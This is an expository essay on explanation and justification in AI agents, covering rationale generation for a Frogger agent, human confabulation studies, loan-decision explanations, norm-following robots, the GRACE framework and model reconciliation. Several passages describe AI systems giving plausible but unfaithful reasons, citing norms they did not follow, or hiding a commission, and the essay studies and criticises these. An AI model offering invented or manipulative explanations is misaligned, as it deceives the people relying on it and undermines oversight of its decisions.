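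In everyday usage, people who ask "why?" often want both an explanation and a justification, and *Asking Why in AI* notes that people commonly define an explanation as "a reason or justification given for an action or belief". According to *Deep opacity and AI* (2025), people who ask why an AI system made a decision about them are often worried that it used the wrong criteria, so they want reasons as well as causes. Miller reports that the philosopher Daniel Dennett draws a related distinction by splitting "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". Physics answers "how come?" for the roundness of planets, while the answer to "what for?" for ball bearings is that a designer wanted them to roll.

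The same statement can both explain an action and justify it. Langley gives the example of a self-driving car that swerves into another car and says this was the only way to avoid a jaywalker. If that is true, the statement explains the swerve and partly justifies it. But if a sensor fault caused the swerve and a jaywalker happened to be there, the statement would justify the swerve without explaining it. An agent can therefore answer an ambiguous "why?" with both an explanation and a justification, provided each is true.

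Some legal writers treat explanation as a component of justification. *The Case Against Explainability* (Wasserman Rozen, Elkin-Koren and Gilad-Bachrach, 2023) follows the legal scholar Gianclaudio Malgieri in describing an explanation as the main factors that led to a decision. A justification adds why the decision was right and just, so "an explanation is part of the justification". This is a sensible rule for courts and public offices, because citizens are entitled to decisions that officials reached properly, and defending a decision therefore has to include how they reached it. The rule makes justification a requirement on the agent's conduct, as in the case of the brown-eyed doctors. But explanation and justification remain distinct, because an official who truthfully admits to having taken a bribe has explained the decision without justifying it.

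Researchers on expert systems used "justification" in yet another way. In Swartout's *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, the justification for a step is the medical knowledge behind it. The danger of high calcium, for example, is a normative reason for reducing the dose of digitalis, and was presumably the programmer's motivating reason for writing the rule that does this. A true explanation of the program's action could include that danger only once Swartout had made knowledge of it part of how the program was created. However, he was justifying the rule, and a well-justified rule can still give a bad result for a patient with a condition it doesn't cover.

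The last objection is that researchers on explainable agents don't keep to the distinction themselves. Langley defines explainable agency and justified agency separately, and only the second definition involves society's norms. Yet in the same paper he writes that early explanation systems recounted their chains of inference when asked to "justify their conclusions", though a chain of inference shows how a program reached a conclusion. Miller lists "justifying autonomous agent behaviour" as an application of explanation several pages before he separates the terms. In *Automated Rationale Generation*, Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019) describe a rationale as a kind of explanation that "justifies an action" in human terms.

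Other papers define "justification" differently. *Defining Explainable AI for Requirements Analysis* (2026) uses the word for any explanation of a specific decision, as opposed to one that teaches the user about the system in general. Biran and McKeown (2017), in *Human-Centric Justification of Machine Learning Predictions*, use it for text that helps people decide whether to trust a prediction, and found that such text significantly helped people tell accurate predictions from inaccurate ones. This kind of text justifies a *belief*, and it may have no bearing on whether anyone should act on the prediction.

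A reader can't tell from the word "explanation" alone whether a system explains its decisions or justifies them. A better guide is how the researchers checked its answers. Comparing the answers with a record of the decision tests explanation, while comparing them with facts and standards that bear on whether the decision was good tests justification. Only asking users whether the answers were satisfying tests neither.

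### Rationales for a game-playing agent

Not everyone agrees with Langley that an agent must give its real reasons. Two years before his paper, *Rationalization* (Ehsan, Harrison and colleagues, 2017) proposed that an agent explain its behaviour as if a human had performed it, even if the explanation doesn't reflect how the agent decided.

Their agent plays *Frogger*, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a busy road and then a river of floating logs. It learns the game by estimating the future reward of each move, so an accurate account of a move might be that it had the highest estimated value in that situation, which wouldn't mean much to most people. The researchers instead recorded 12 people thinking aloud as they played, and collected 225 actions, each paired with a spoken reason. From these they built a grammar that generates a suitable sentence for any move. They then trained a neural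 network of the kind used in machine translation to turn a move, along with the game situation before and after it, into such a sentence.

On three game maps, the network's sentence matched the right rule of the grammar in 69% to 80% of cases. Always using the most common rule was right in only 17% to 20%. These figures measure whether a sentence suits the situation. They don't measure whether it gives the agent's reason, and they couldn't, because the network never receives that information. Its output can be written as a function of its input:

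r = g(s₁, a, s₂)

Suppose one agent moves right to avoid a car, and another moves right because a programming error makes it prefer the right-hand side of the screen. If the situations before and after the move are the same for both agents, then so is the rationale given for the move. That rationale can be true of the first agent, but only by luck.

In a 2019 paper, Ehsan and colleagues trained two versions of their explanation generator, one that received only the 7-by-7 grid of squares around the frog and one that received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the first produced a sentence about avoiding cars to the left and in front, and the second produced one about being more centred, to have more time to react. The stated reason for the move therefore depended on which generator the researchers attached to the agent.

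Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that rationale generation sacrifices an accurate view of the agent's decision-making for speed, and that users who need deeper explanations may also need other tools. They replaced the term "rationalization" with "rationale generation", partly because the older term suggests making excuses.

They argue for rationales on the grounds that non-experts can understand them immediately, and that an agent that communicates like a person may inspire more confidence and rapport. In the 2017 study, people found the rationalising robot more satisfying than the alternatives. But one alternative only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and the other displayed numerical values. Neither gave a true reason in plain English, so the result doesn't show that people prefer a plausible story to an accurate explanation they can understand. In the 2019 study, participants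 preferred detailed rationales for forming a stable mental model of the agent. But a stable model can be wrong. The travel assistant with the hidden commission, for example, would give its passengers a stable but false idea of how it chooses.

Miller mentions a more general argument for rationales, which is that if an explanation is meant to generate trust, persuading people that a decision is correct could sometimes matter more than giving them the true cause. But he notes that the explainer then wants trust while the listener wants to understand. Wasserman Rozen and colleagues fear that this leaves people open to manipulation. They cite research in which people were more willing to comply with a computer's request when it came with a "placebic" justification, one with no real content. They also reproduce a survey of hundreds of papers on explanation, which found growing interest in persuading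 users and increasing their trust, while interest in showing how systems work was flat or falling.

Langley has the stronger argument when someone is asking for the agent's reasons, but generated rationales can still be useful as commentary. For example, "there are cars to the left" correctly describes the board and may help a beginner learn *Frogger*. It becomes misleading when the agent adds "because" and so presents it as the reason for its move.

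### People invent reasons too

Ehsan and colleagues also defend rationalisation on the grounds that people do it. People may lack full conscious access to the reasons for their behaviour, and when pressed they create plausible explanations on the spot. Others accept these explanations as some insight into the speaker's mind, so it may seem unfair to demand more from a machine.

The psychological evidence for this is good. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson reported an experiment in which shoppers examined four identical pairs of nylon stockings and chose the best. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but none mentioned its position as a reason. When asked directly whether position could have affected their choice, virtually all of them denied it.

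In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues found an effect they called choice blindness. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. In some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give the participant the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants detected no more than about a quarter of the swaps. When they missed a swap, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made. Some of these reasons referred to details that only the wrong photograph showed, so they can't have produced the original choice.

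Both experiments involved quick choices with little at stake. Someone who has spent a week deciding whether to move house can probably report more of their reasoning, and Langley thinks that people's later reports, though "seldom perfect", are often important evidence of how they decided. Still, the experiments show that people can sincerely give false reasons, and that a speaker's confidence doesn't prove the reasons are accurate.

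They also cast doubt on the human explanations that rationale generators learn from. In the 2019 study, the game paused for ten seconds after each move so the player could explain it. If players sometimes invent their reasons, a network trained on their explanations learns to imitate accounts that may not explain even the players' own moves.

None of this shows that agents should be allowed to invent reasons. A planning agent can store a complete record of its decisions and replay it later, which people can't do, so having it make up reasons would copy a human limitation it doesn't have. Knoks and Slavkovik also observe that we often expect more from machines than from people. If someone serves a vegan lunch and says they thought it was right, we may readily accept that, but we would be less ready to take an artificial agent's word for it. One reason may be that we already know a lot about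 how people think and usually much less about how a machine reaches its decisions. Whether agents built on language models invent reasons in a similar way is a separate empirical question.

### What a bank owes a rejected borrower

The distinction has practical consequences when an AI system decides whether someone gets a loan. *Against Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Law* (Górski, 2026) gives the example of a person whom a bank turns down because of an automated credit score. Common technical methods might show that being 55 contributed 40% towards the rejection, or that the bank would have approved them if they had been 50 or younger. Górski argues that consumers often can't do anything with such information, which software engineers developed for their own use.

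Górski's argument relies on a distinction from the philosophy of science between the context of discovery, which is how somebody arrived at a result, and the context of justification, which is the reasoning they offer in support of it. We expect a judge to present the facts of the case, the relevant law, and an argument from these to the verdict, not a record of their neural activity or wandering thoughts during the hearing. Górski wants banks to similarly give borrowers the facts, the legal and contractual provisions that apply, and a chain of reasoning that the borrower can challenge. A bank shouldn't simply state that the computer decided, just as a judge in Poland who relies on an expert can't simply state that the expert did.

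EU law can be read this way. The Consumer Credit Directive entitles consumers to a clear and comprehensible explanation of an automated credit assessment, including its logic, its significance and its effects on the decision. (The AI Act's own right to an explanation applies only where other EU law does not already provide one.) Courts have often read similar wording in the EU's data protection law narrowly. A court in Amsterdam, for example, required a company to disclose only the general weights of the factors across all cases. These weights can mislead an individual, because income may carry half the weight overall even when credit history decides that person's application.

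Despite the title, Górski argues that the right to explanation should cover "not only" the technical account but also a legal justification. This is more defensible than replacing the technical account with a justification, because a justification alone could hide what the law is meant to prevent. Suppose a bank's scoring model rejects applicants from certain neighbourhoods, most of whom belong to one ethnic group. The bank could still write an accurate, well-argued letter about an applicant's debts. Someone would have to examine how the model reached its score to find out that the debts made no difference.

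Górski suggests that language models could produce these justifications, supported by expert-written rules because the models can state falsehoods as fact. The rules might keep false claims out of the letter, but they alone wouldn't ensure that the debts it cites affected the decision. To ensure that, the system would have to take the letter's grounds from an account of the individual decision and test whether changing them changes the score.

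Wasserman Rozen and colleagues are more sceptical about what explanations can do for the people who receive them. They identify four purposes of giving reasons in law: to improve the decision, to let people contest it, to respect human agency, and to strengthen the decision-maker's authority. Having to give reasons improves human decisions because people decide more carefully when they know they will have to explain them. This doesn't happen with a prediction program, because other software generates the explanations afterwards and they don't affect the prediction. They conclude that strengthening authority is the only one of the four purposes that explanations for end users serve well, which is worrying if the explanations are convincing but unreliable.

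They may underestimate the effect on developers, which they mention but expect to be small. Van Lent and colleagues removed questions from their training game, which suggests that explanations can embarrass the people who build a system, but also that those people may respond by hiding the answers. Regulators could prevent that by deciding which questions a system has to answer.

Two further papers show how much a single "right to explanation" has to cover. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (2026) separates the justification of using a model at all from recourse, which looks forward, and contestability, which looks back at the prediction. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) lists four functions of explanation and holds that fulfilling one doesn't automatically fulfil the others. For the rejected borrower, they come to four questions:

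- Which facts about me led to the rejection?
- Why is it fair to use those facts?
- What can I change, or have corrected?
- Who approved this decision, and who supervises them?

A borrower who is refused a loan may ask why the model refused it, whether the refusal was justified, and what would change the decision. Only the first question is a request for an explanation in the strict sense, but the borrower needs a true answer to it before answers to the others are of much use. If the model went by postcode, a defence of using debts as a criterion is irrelevant, and paying off the debts won't get the borrower a loan.

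## Explaining an action by the norms it follows

The person who asked the travel assistant to get them to a meeting gave it one goal. They also expected it to respect rules they never mentioned, such as not booking a seat reserved for wheelchair users and not cancelling a taxi without asking. Langley calls such rules norms. They include laws, military orders, customs and moral principles, and people mostly follow them without a reminder. A hungry person buys food instead of stealing it, for example, and a passenger waits in the bus queue. In his 2019 paper, Langley defines two abilities that involve norms:

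- An agent has normative agency if, "to the extent possible", it follows the norms of its society.
- An agent has justified agency if it follows society's norms and explains its activities in terms of them.

His main example is a human driver taking a friend with a ruptured appendix to hospital. The driver speeds, weaves through traffic, runs red lights and drives on a sidewalk, though he takes care not to hit anyone. Afterwards the driver explains that he thought his friend's life was in danger, so reaching the hospital quickly mattered more than courtesy or traffic law. The phrase "to the extent possible" covers cases like this, where obeying one norm means breaking others.

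The driver's answer could be a true explanation and still a poor justification, for instance if an ambulance had been waiting outside.

### Langley's hypothesis

Langley hypothesizes that any agent with explainable agency and normative agency will also have justified agency, without developers having to add anything else.

He bases this on the idea that norms are a kind of goal. Planning programs already handle goals that apply throughout a plan, such as never entering a certain area, and "never drive on the sidewalk" has the same form. An agent that records how each option affects its goals could do the same for its norms, then retrieve and report both in the same way. In its entry for 8:50, the travel assistant would record that cancelling the taxi without asking broke a norm, and why it did so anyway.

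Langley argues that the hypothesis could be false, though some readers will think it true by definition. The definition of justified agency requires both abilities but doesn't imply that they are enough. Norms might need richer explanations than goals do, or kinds of reasoning that planners lack. *Requirements for an Artificial Agent with Norm Competence* (2019) gave grounds for caution when it reported that nobody had a solid model of how people represent, activate and learn norms.

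Langley proposed testing the hypothesis with a lesion study, which compares how a system behaves with and without some of its parts. Developers would extend an existing agent to explain its past activities, separately extend it to follow norms, and check that each extension works. They would then combine the two and see whether the agent gives acceptable explanations in terms of norms. If it doesn't, they would look for what is missing. Langley suggested running the test in a simulated city with traffic signals and pedestrians.

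Nobody appears to have published such a test. Langley planned to extend his PUG architecture to follow norms as well as explain itself. *Generating Justifications for Norm-related Agent Decisions* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019) comes closest. It describes a simulated shopping robot built to meet Langley's definition of justified agency, but the experiment compared styles of answer, not agents with and without certain parts.

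### What people ask of a social robot

*Explaining in Time* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2021) uses the same robot to illustrate what explanations from social robots should contain. It identifies three things people may want to know: how the robot came to act as it did (a causal demand), what it was trying to achieve (a purposive demand), and which norms it took into account.

One example is a patrol robot near Los Angeles. When a fight broke out, a bystander pressed the robot's buttons to call the police. The buttons didn't do that, and the robot kept patrolling and telling people not to litter. If the bystander had asked why it wouldn't call the police, the robot could have described its purpose, cited a rule such as staying off the sand, or explained that only an authorised city official could redirect it.

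Leaving norms out of an explanation can make sensible behaviour look like a fault. Arnold and colleagues describe a robot with a low battery that stays where it is because a child is blocking its charging station. Unless the robot mentions the child, people will think it has simply failed to recharge.

But an explanation should cite a norm only if that norm actually guided the robot. Suppose a robot hurts someone and says "I'm just trying to help", although nothing in its design represents helping. Arnold and colleagues call such explanations "crass and manipulative", because nothing connects the norm to the robot's choice. They are arguably worse than the *Frogger* agent's invented rationales, which only mislead people about a game, because they also invite people to excuse what the robot did.

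Arnold and colleagues insist that "Explanations are not justifications", even when the explanation consists of norms. The purpose of citing a norm is to describe accurately why the robot acted, not to absolve it of blame. If the purpose were to justify the action, the robot could cite whichever norm sounded best.

### The robot in the shop

The robot in the example goes to a shop that sells a pair of glasses and a watch. Its owner wants both but has given it enough money for only one. The robot can pick up, put down and buy objects, and it can leave the shop. It has two rules, which Arnold and colleagues write in temporal logic, a formal language for describing what happens over time:

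1. ∀x. F(holding(x) ∧ leftStore)
2. ∀x. G¬(holding(x) ∧ ¬bought(x) ∧ leftStore)

Here ∀x means "for every object x", F means "now or at some later time", G means "now and at all later times", ∧ means "and", and ¬ means "not". The first rule is to leave with as many objects as possible. The second is not to shoplift, meaning the robot should never be outside the shop with an object it hasn't bought. The robot counts the objects for which each rule is broken, so leaving one object behind is better than leaving two.

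Each rule also has a priority and a weight. The robot never breaks a higher-priority rule to satisfy a lower-priority one, however many violations of the lower rule it would avoid. Weights matter only between rules of equal priority. In that case, the robot prefers kᵢ violations of rule i to kⱼ violations of rule j if kᵢwᵢ < kⱼwⱼ. In the example, both weights are 1, but the rule against shoplifting has the higher priority. The robot's main options are:

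| What the robot does | Objects stolen | Objects left behind |
|---|---|---|
| Buys one object and leaves the other | 0 | 1 |
| Buys one object and steals the other | 1 | 0 |
| Steals both | 2 | 0 |
| Leaves with nothing | 0 | 2 |

The robot compares thefts first, which rules out both options that involve stealing. It then compares the number of objects left behind, so it buys one object. Its rules don't favour either object, and it happens to buy the glasses.

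If the rules had equal priority, stealing the second object would be as good as leaving it behind, since each would carry a penalty of 1. Raising the weight of the shoplifting rule to 10 would prevent that theft but not every theft. Suppose the robot had paid for 20 small objects and could carry them only in a bag it couldn't afford. Leaving the objects behind would carry a penalty of 20 and stealing the bag a penalty of 10, so the robot would steal the bag, which it would never do under the original priorities.

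When someone asks why, the robot treats the question as being about a statement ψ that describes what it did. It then goes through up to three steps:

1. It checks whether ψ is true. If someone asks why it didn't buy anything, it replies that it bought the glasses.
2. If ψ is true, it looks for a course of action that would have made ψ false. If someone asks why it didn't *buy* everything, there is no such course of action, so it replies that buying everything was impossible.
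3. If there are alternatives, it picks the one that breaks its rules least and compares that with what it did.

The third step produces the answer when the owner asks why the robot didn't *leave with* everything. The robot replies that it could have, "but that would have broken more important rules". If the owner asks more, it explains that it would have picked up both objects, bought the watch and left with glasses it hadn't bought, which is worse than leaving without the watch.

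The shop robot can distinguish what it couldn't do from what it wasn't allowed to do. Sridharan's table-top robot could answer "why not" only when the alternative was impossible. The shop robot can also say when it had no reason for a choice. When asked why it bought the glasses, it replies that it could have bought the watch instead without breaking more important rules. The shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's stocking experiment were in much the same position, but they gave reasons for their choices.

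The robot works out these alternatives when someone asks, rather than retrieving them from memory as Langley proposed. Its answers are still faithful because the planner chooses between courses of action only by how much each one breaks the rules. This depends on the robot knowing exactly what each action will do, and Arnold and colleagues acknowledge that a physical robot wouldn't know this.

### From formula to sentence

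Kasenberg and colleagues explain how the robot puts its rules into English. For the rule against shoplifting, the program first moves the "not" to the front, turning "always not" into "not eventually". It then makes the action, leaving the store, the main verb, and attaches the other conditions as "while holding" and "which I have not bought". Finally, it replaces the variable with "any thing", drops "eventually" and negates the sentence. This produces a sentence meaning that the robot does not leave the store while holding anything it has not bought. To state this as a rule, the program adds "must". Other templates add "could have" for alternatives and "is worse than" for comparisons.

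A fixed procedure builds each sentence from the formula the planner uses, so the robot can't cite a rule it doesn't have. But the procedure handles only simple formulas and can't yet express a rule that contains "or".

In a study with 89 participants, Kasenberg and colleagues compared these full answers with two other kinds. Vague answers stated, for example, that acting otherwise would have broken more important rules, without naming those rules. Literal answers put the formulas into English almost symbol by symbol. People who read the full answers reported understanding the robot and its decisions better than people who read either of the other kinds. They also trusted its ability to obey norms more than people who read the literal answers did. The difference in trust between full and vague answers was not statistically significant (p = 0.060), although the researchers count their hypothesis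 about trust as confirmed.

The study doesn't test Langley's hypothesis, because the robot had the same norms and planner in every condition. But the robot's design supports the hypothesis by showing that treating norms as goals works, at least in a shop with two objects. The robot's errand and the ban on shoplifting are formulas in the same language, and the same planner and explanation program handle both.

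### Norms an agent follows without representing them

Arnold and colleagues also describe a delivery robot in Pittsburgh that, while waiting for a crossing light, blocked the kerb ramp a student in a wheelchair needed, leaving the student stuck in the street. The company promised to change the robot's map so that the robot wouldn't block such places. With the corrected map, the robot would follow the norm of not blocking wheelchair users without representing that norm. At best, it could report that its map marks that spot as a place not to wait. Swartout's digitalis program had the same problem, since it could state its reduction factor but not the medical reason for it.

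Training can have the same effect. If developers penalise the shop robot for every theft until it stops stealing, it has normative agency by Langley's definition, which concerns only what the agent does. But if its owner asks why it didn't steal the watch, the most it can truthfully report is that stealing it had a lower estimated value. In *Acting for the Right Reasons*, Baum, Dargasz and colleagues (2024) criticise moral training by reward partly because it leaves an agent's actions without an explicit justification.

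This isn't yet a counterexample to the hypothesis, since Langley denies that agents with opaque policies have explainable agency. A mixed design is harder for him to dismiss. The travel assistant might have a readable planner but also a trained filter that removes seats reserved for wheelchair users before they reach the planner. The assistant would then follow the norm and could explain why it chose one of the remaining seats over another, but it couldn't cite the norm.

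Langley could reply that this assistant can't fully explain itself, because it can't explain why the filter removed those seats. He also ends his paper with a narrower claim, about agents that *use* norms in making decisions. The example doesn't refute that claim, but the claim is close to true by definition, because an agent that decides by norms and can report its reasons can report its norms. The main thing left to test is whether planners can treat all norms as goals.

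### Two norms in conflict

An agent can easily explain a conflict between norms if it knows which norm matters more. In *Representation, Justification and Explanation in a Value Driven Agent* (2018), an agent explains that it issued a warning about a patient because minimising harm to the patient, even with some loss of the patient's autonomy, is ethically preferable to staying ready for other tasks.

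A fixed order of norms can be too crude, though. If medical needs always outranked traffic laws, a sprained ankle would excuse running a red light. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes a logic by the philosopher John Horty in which the order itself can depend on reasons. An agent using it would have to explain why one norm outranked the other in that case, as the hospital driver did.

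Sometimes an agent has no order of priority for its norms. In an example from Baum and colleagues, a robot is delivering a package across a narrow bridge. Someone is drowning, and the robot can't reach them without pushing another person off the bridge. It has one rule to wait while someone is on the bridge and another to rescue anyone who is drowning. If it hasn't learned which comes first, it picks one at random. If it waits, it can truthfully say that it did so because someone was on the bridge. But if someone asks why it waited *instead of rescuing the drowning person*, the only true answer is that it chose at random. A human judge can then tell it that it should have attempted the rescue, and it will put the rescue rule first in future.

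Baum and colleagues call an action internally justified if the agent's own reasons support it, and externally justified if the reasons that actually apply support it. Waiting was internally justified by the robot's own rules, but it wasn't externally justified if saving the drowning person really mattered more. A faithful account of the robot's reasons can establish only internal justification.

Jahn, Muskalla and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Up with Normatively Monolithic Agency with GRACE*, extend this approach to agents of almost any design, including language models. GRACE (Governor for Reason-Aligned ContainmEnt) divides each decision among three modules:

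- The Moral Module applies explicit rules to an observation o and works out which kinds of action are permissible: Φ = MM(o).
- The Decision-Making Module, which contains the original agent, proposes a specific action: a′ = DMM(Φ, o).
- The Guard checks the proposal and blocks it if it doesn't belong to a permissible kind: a = Guard(a′, Φ, o).

A Moral Advisor, such as a human overseer, corrects mistakes and gives reasons for the corrections.

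Jahn and colleagues illustrate GRACE with an imaginary AI therapist. The therapist starts with rules to protect private data and follow patients' wishes. A patient writes that they are going to the park and will hurt themselves. Their location is private, so the therapist does nothing. The Moral Advisor objects that it should have reported a foreseeable risk of harm, and the Moral Module adds a rule to report such risks and ranks it above the privacy rule.

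The patient then sends the same message with a request not to intervene. Reporting the risk now conflicts with following the patient's wish. The Moral Module has no ranking for those two rules, so it permits both and leaves the choice to the Decision-Making Module. If that module is a language model and decides to call for help, the Guard can check that it is calling an emergency number. The therapist can use its norms to explain why calling was permissible, but not why it called instead of respecting the patient's wish, which is probably what the patient would most want to know. Handing unresolved conflicts to a person would avoid the problem.

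GRACE also conflicts with the idea that norms are a kind of goal. Jahn and colleagues argue that combining norms and goals in a single policy makes decisions opaque, brittle, and hard to contest or verify. Their argument is convincing for neural networks, but the shop robot combines the two in one planner and can still explain itself. A separate module for norms therefore seems necessary mainly when the rest of the agent is opaque. GRACE has two proof-of-concept implementations, but Jahn and colleagues have yet to evaluate how good its justifications are.

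### When the listener rejects the norm

An agent can accurately explain an action by citing a norm that the listener doesn't accept. In *Socially Intelligent Genetic Agents for the Emergence of Explicit Norms* (2022), software agents decide whether to let their owners' phones ring. Suppose Alice's agent lets her phone ring during a meeting because the call is from her family, and Bob's agent has no norm about family calls. If Alice's agent gives no explanation, Bob's agent assumes it broke the norm about meetings and penalises Alice. If Alice's agent cites the family norm, Bob's agent evaluates this accurate explanation but may still not accept it as a justification.

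This case shows a gap in Langley's test, which requires an agent's explanations to be "acceptable". If they had to be acceptable to every listener, an agent could pass by telling each person what they wanted to hear. *Value-Based Rationales Improve Social Experience* (2024) describes agents that share only the information that fits both their own values and the listener's. In a simulated pandemic, this improved the agents' social experience and helped them resolve conflicts. An agent can reasonably choose which true reasons to mention, but its account is no longer faithful if it leaves out the norm that settled its decision.

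People may not need to agree with a norm for it to affect their view of a robot. *The Power of Justifications to Repair Human-Robot Trust, Even Under Moral Disagreement* reports three experiments with 3,596 participants. Justifications, which stated the norms and values an action upheld, reduced disapproval and restored trust more than mere explanations did, even among people who disagreed with the action. By contrast, *Framing Effects on Judgments of Social Robots' (Im)Moral Behaviors* found that how a robot framed its explanation made little difference to moral judgments or trust. If citing norms does restore trust, citing a norm the robot didn't follow might work as well as citing one it did, because listeners usually can't tell the difference.

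A listener who rejects a norm may also want to change it. In *Engaging in Dialogue about an Agent's Norms and Behaviors* (Kasenberg, Roque and colleagues, 2019), the shop robot's owner can add and remove rules in conversation, or ask what the robot would have done under different rules. Without the rule about leaving with everything, it would simply have left the shop. New rules take priority over old ones, and nothing yet prevents a malicious user from removing the ban on shoplifting. Kasenberg and colleagues suggest making some moral norms impossible to remove.

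The robot can also confuse explanation with evaluation if its rules change. If the owner tells it after its trip that it must not leave the store, the robot will list this among the rules it broke, even though the rule didn't exist when it left. This correctly evaluates the trip by the new rules, but those rules can't explain what the robot did. To answer questions about past actions accurately, it would have to store the rules it had at the time.

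## How a person comes to see an agent's plan as a solution

An agent can keep perfect records, follow every norm and answer each question truthfully, but the person it works for may still think it has made a mistake. When the travel assistant cancels the taxi, someone who believes the bridge is open will assume the agent got it wrong. They may rebook the taxi before they think to ask why.

Yu Zhang's research group at Arizona State University holds that an agent must do more than find a solution. In *Progressive Explanation Generation for Human-robot Teaming*, Zhang and Zakershahrak (2019) wrote that an explainable agent must "also make sure that the solution is perceived as such". In *Order Matters*, Zakershahrak, Marpally and colleagues (2020) specified that the agent's "human peers" must perceive it this way. They warned that people may otherwise take the agent's help for a mere interruption.

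Both papers present this as the key requirement of explainable agency, but Langley and colleagues, whom they cite for the term, required less. Langley's agent still has all the required abilities if a listener understands its answers but remains unconvinced, though it may get poor ratings for trust. Zhang's group also requires that the listener be convinced. Their requirement applies even before anyone asks a question, and it can affect which plan the agent chooses, because some plans need no explanation.

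Zahedi and Kambhampati's survey *Human-AI Symbiosis* (2021) contains a narrower version of the demand. They write that when an AI system complements a person, the person must also recognise the help, but they don't require this when people help the system.

An agent cannot literally "make sure" that people see its plan as a solution, because it cannot guarantee what a tired or stubborn person will believe. A more reasonable requirement is that the agent give people enough information to recognise the solution if they think it through.

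### Two models of the same journey

Zhang's group traces the problem to a difference between two models. The agent's model is what the agent takes to be true of the task: the present situation, the goal, the available actions, and what each action requires, changes and costs. The human's model is what the person believes about the same things, which is the basis for what they expect the agent to do. In the travel example, both models include the same goal and the same three ways of travelling (taxi over the bridge, taxi by the detour, and train), but they differ on whether the bridge is open.

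The phrase "human's model" can refer to either of two models that *Explainable Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and Kambhampati, 2024) separates: the model people use to plan their own actions and their model of the agent. Someone who always takes taxis may still expect an assistant to book whatever is fastest. Whether the assistant's behaviour surprises them depends on their model of the assistant, and the assistant can't learn that model from their past taxi trips alone.

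According to Zhang's group, when the two models lead to different plans, the agent can act as the person expects, announce what it intends, or explain itself.

To act as expected, the agent looks for an explicable plan, which is the plan that works in its own model and is closest to one the person expects. Closeness can be measured by cost or by the actions the plans share. Sreedharan and colleagues give the example of a robot crossing a room. The person expects it to go straight to its goal, so the straight route is the explicable plan, but the robot would prefer a longer route because its outstretched arm might hit a wall.

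Legible behaviour helps an observer work out which goal the agent is pursuing. If a robot could be heading for any of three doors, its motion is legible when its first steps already point to one of them. The order of the travel assistant's actions can also show its goal. If it buys the train ticket before cancelling the taxi, the person can see that the trip is still on, whereas if it cancels the taxi first, they may think the meeting is off.

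Acting as expected has drawbacks and is sometimes impossible. The person expects the agent to keep the taxi, but the taxi would get them to the meeting at 10:20. Sreedharan and colleagues therefore use the human's model to guide the choice of plan, and still check every plan against the agent's own model. For recurring tasks, they also suggest changing the environment to make the expected plan practical.

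Announcing an intention takes less effort than explaining a plan. Zakershahrak, Gong and colleagues (2019) note in *Online Explanation Generation for Planning Tasks in Human-Robot Teaming* that knowing what comes next is sometimes enough to make sense of a puzzling action. The cancellation looks less alarming once the person knows that the assistant will buy a train ticket next. But they still don't know why the assistant prefers a 45-minute train to a 30-minute taxi.

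### Closing the gap

In *Plan Explanations as Model Reconciliation*, Chakraborti, Sreedharan, Zhang and colleagues (2017) worked out what an explanation should contain when the person's model differs from the agent's. They criticised earlier planners for explaining plans entirely in terms of their own models, a "soliloquy" that helps only experts who already know those models well. In model reconciliation, the agent instead corrects the person's model until the plan makes sense in it.

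They treat a model M as a set of features, written Γ(M). Each feature is one small statement, such as "the bridge is open at the start", "the goal is to be at the meeting by 10:00", or "the train costs 45 minutes". Call the agent's model Mᴬ and the human's model Mᴴ. The cost of a plan π in a model M is C(π, M), which is infinite if the plan doesn't reach the goal in that model. The cost of the best plan in M is C*(M). The difference shows how much worse π looks than the best plan:

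gap(π, M) = C(π, M) − C*(M)

The agent starts with a plan that has a gap of 0 in its own model but a larger gap in the human's. An explanation is a set of changes that turns Mᴴ into a new model M′ and meets two conditions:

- Every change agrees with the agent's model. The agent may add only features that are in Γ(Mᴬ) and remove only features that are not.
- The gap shrinks: gap(π, M′) < gap(π, Mᴴ).

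An explanation is *complete* if it reduces the gap to 0, so that the person can't think of a better plan. It is *minimally complete* if no complete explanation makes fewer changes.

Suppose that the railway is running a faster train this morning, which takes 43 minutes instead of 45, and that the person doesn't know this either. They do know how long the detour takes. The assistant could correct either belief or both:

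| What the person learns | Best taxi route, in their model | Train, in their model | Gap for the train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 30 minutes | 45 minutes | 15 |
| The train takes 43 minutes | 30 minutes | 43 minutes | 13 |
| The bridge has closed | 75 minutes | 45 minutes | 0 |
| Both facts | 75 minutes | 43 minutes | 0 |

Learning about the faster train reduces the gap, so it is an explanation, but an incomplete one, because the person still thinks the taxi would be quicker. Learning about the bridge closes the gap by itself, and since no explanation can be shorter than a single fact, it is minimally complete. (Strictly, the taxi plan's cost is then infinite, because it misses the meeting.)

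Zhang and Zakershahrak proposed a stricter definition, under which the person must also end up with the right cost for the plan. The assistant would have to mention the 43 minutes too. The stricter definition makes sense if the person will act on the figure, for example by telling a colleague when to expect them.

Chakraborti and colleagues compared minimal explanations with two simpler kinds. A model patch lists every difference between the models, while a plan patch lists only those that concern actions in the plan. The assistant's plan uses the train and not a taxi, so its plan patch would mention the faster train but leave out the bridge. An agent often chooses a plan because of something about the option it rejected, so describing the chosen plan more fully may not help.

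### Searching for the shortest explanation

To find a minimally complete explanation, the program starts from the person's model and tries single corrections, then pairs, then sets of three, and so on. Each time, it works out the best plan in the corrected model and checks whether the agent's plan is as good. Because it tries smaller sets first, the first complete explanation it finds is also the shortest. To save time, it prioritizes corrections that affect either the agent's plan or the plan the person expects.

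The search can be slow because n differences between the planner's model and the human's produce 2ⁿ possible models. Chakraborti and colleagues tested it on standard planning problems, creating each human's model by deleting random parts of the planner's. In problems about stacking blocks, the models differed in ten ways, but two or three corrections were enough. In delivery problems, explanations needed four or five of the five possible corrections. For one block problem, the search took 18 seconds with three differences and almost two hours with ten. The researchers also offer an approximate version that uses quicker checks but doesn't guarantee that the explanation is complete.

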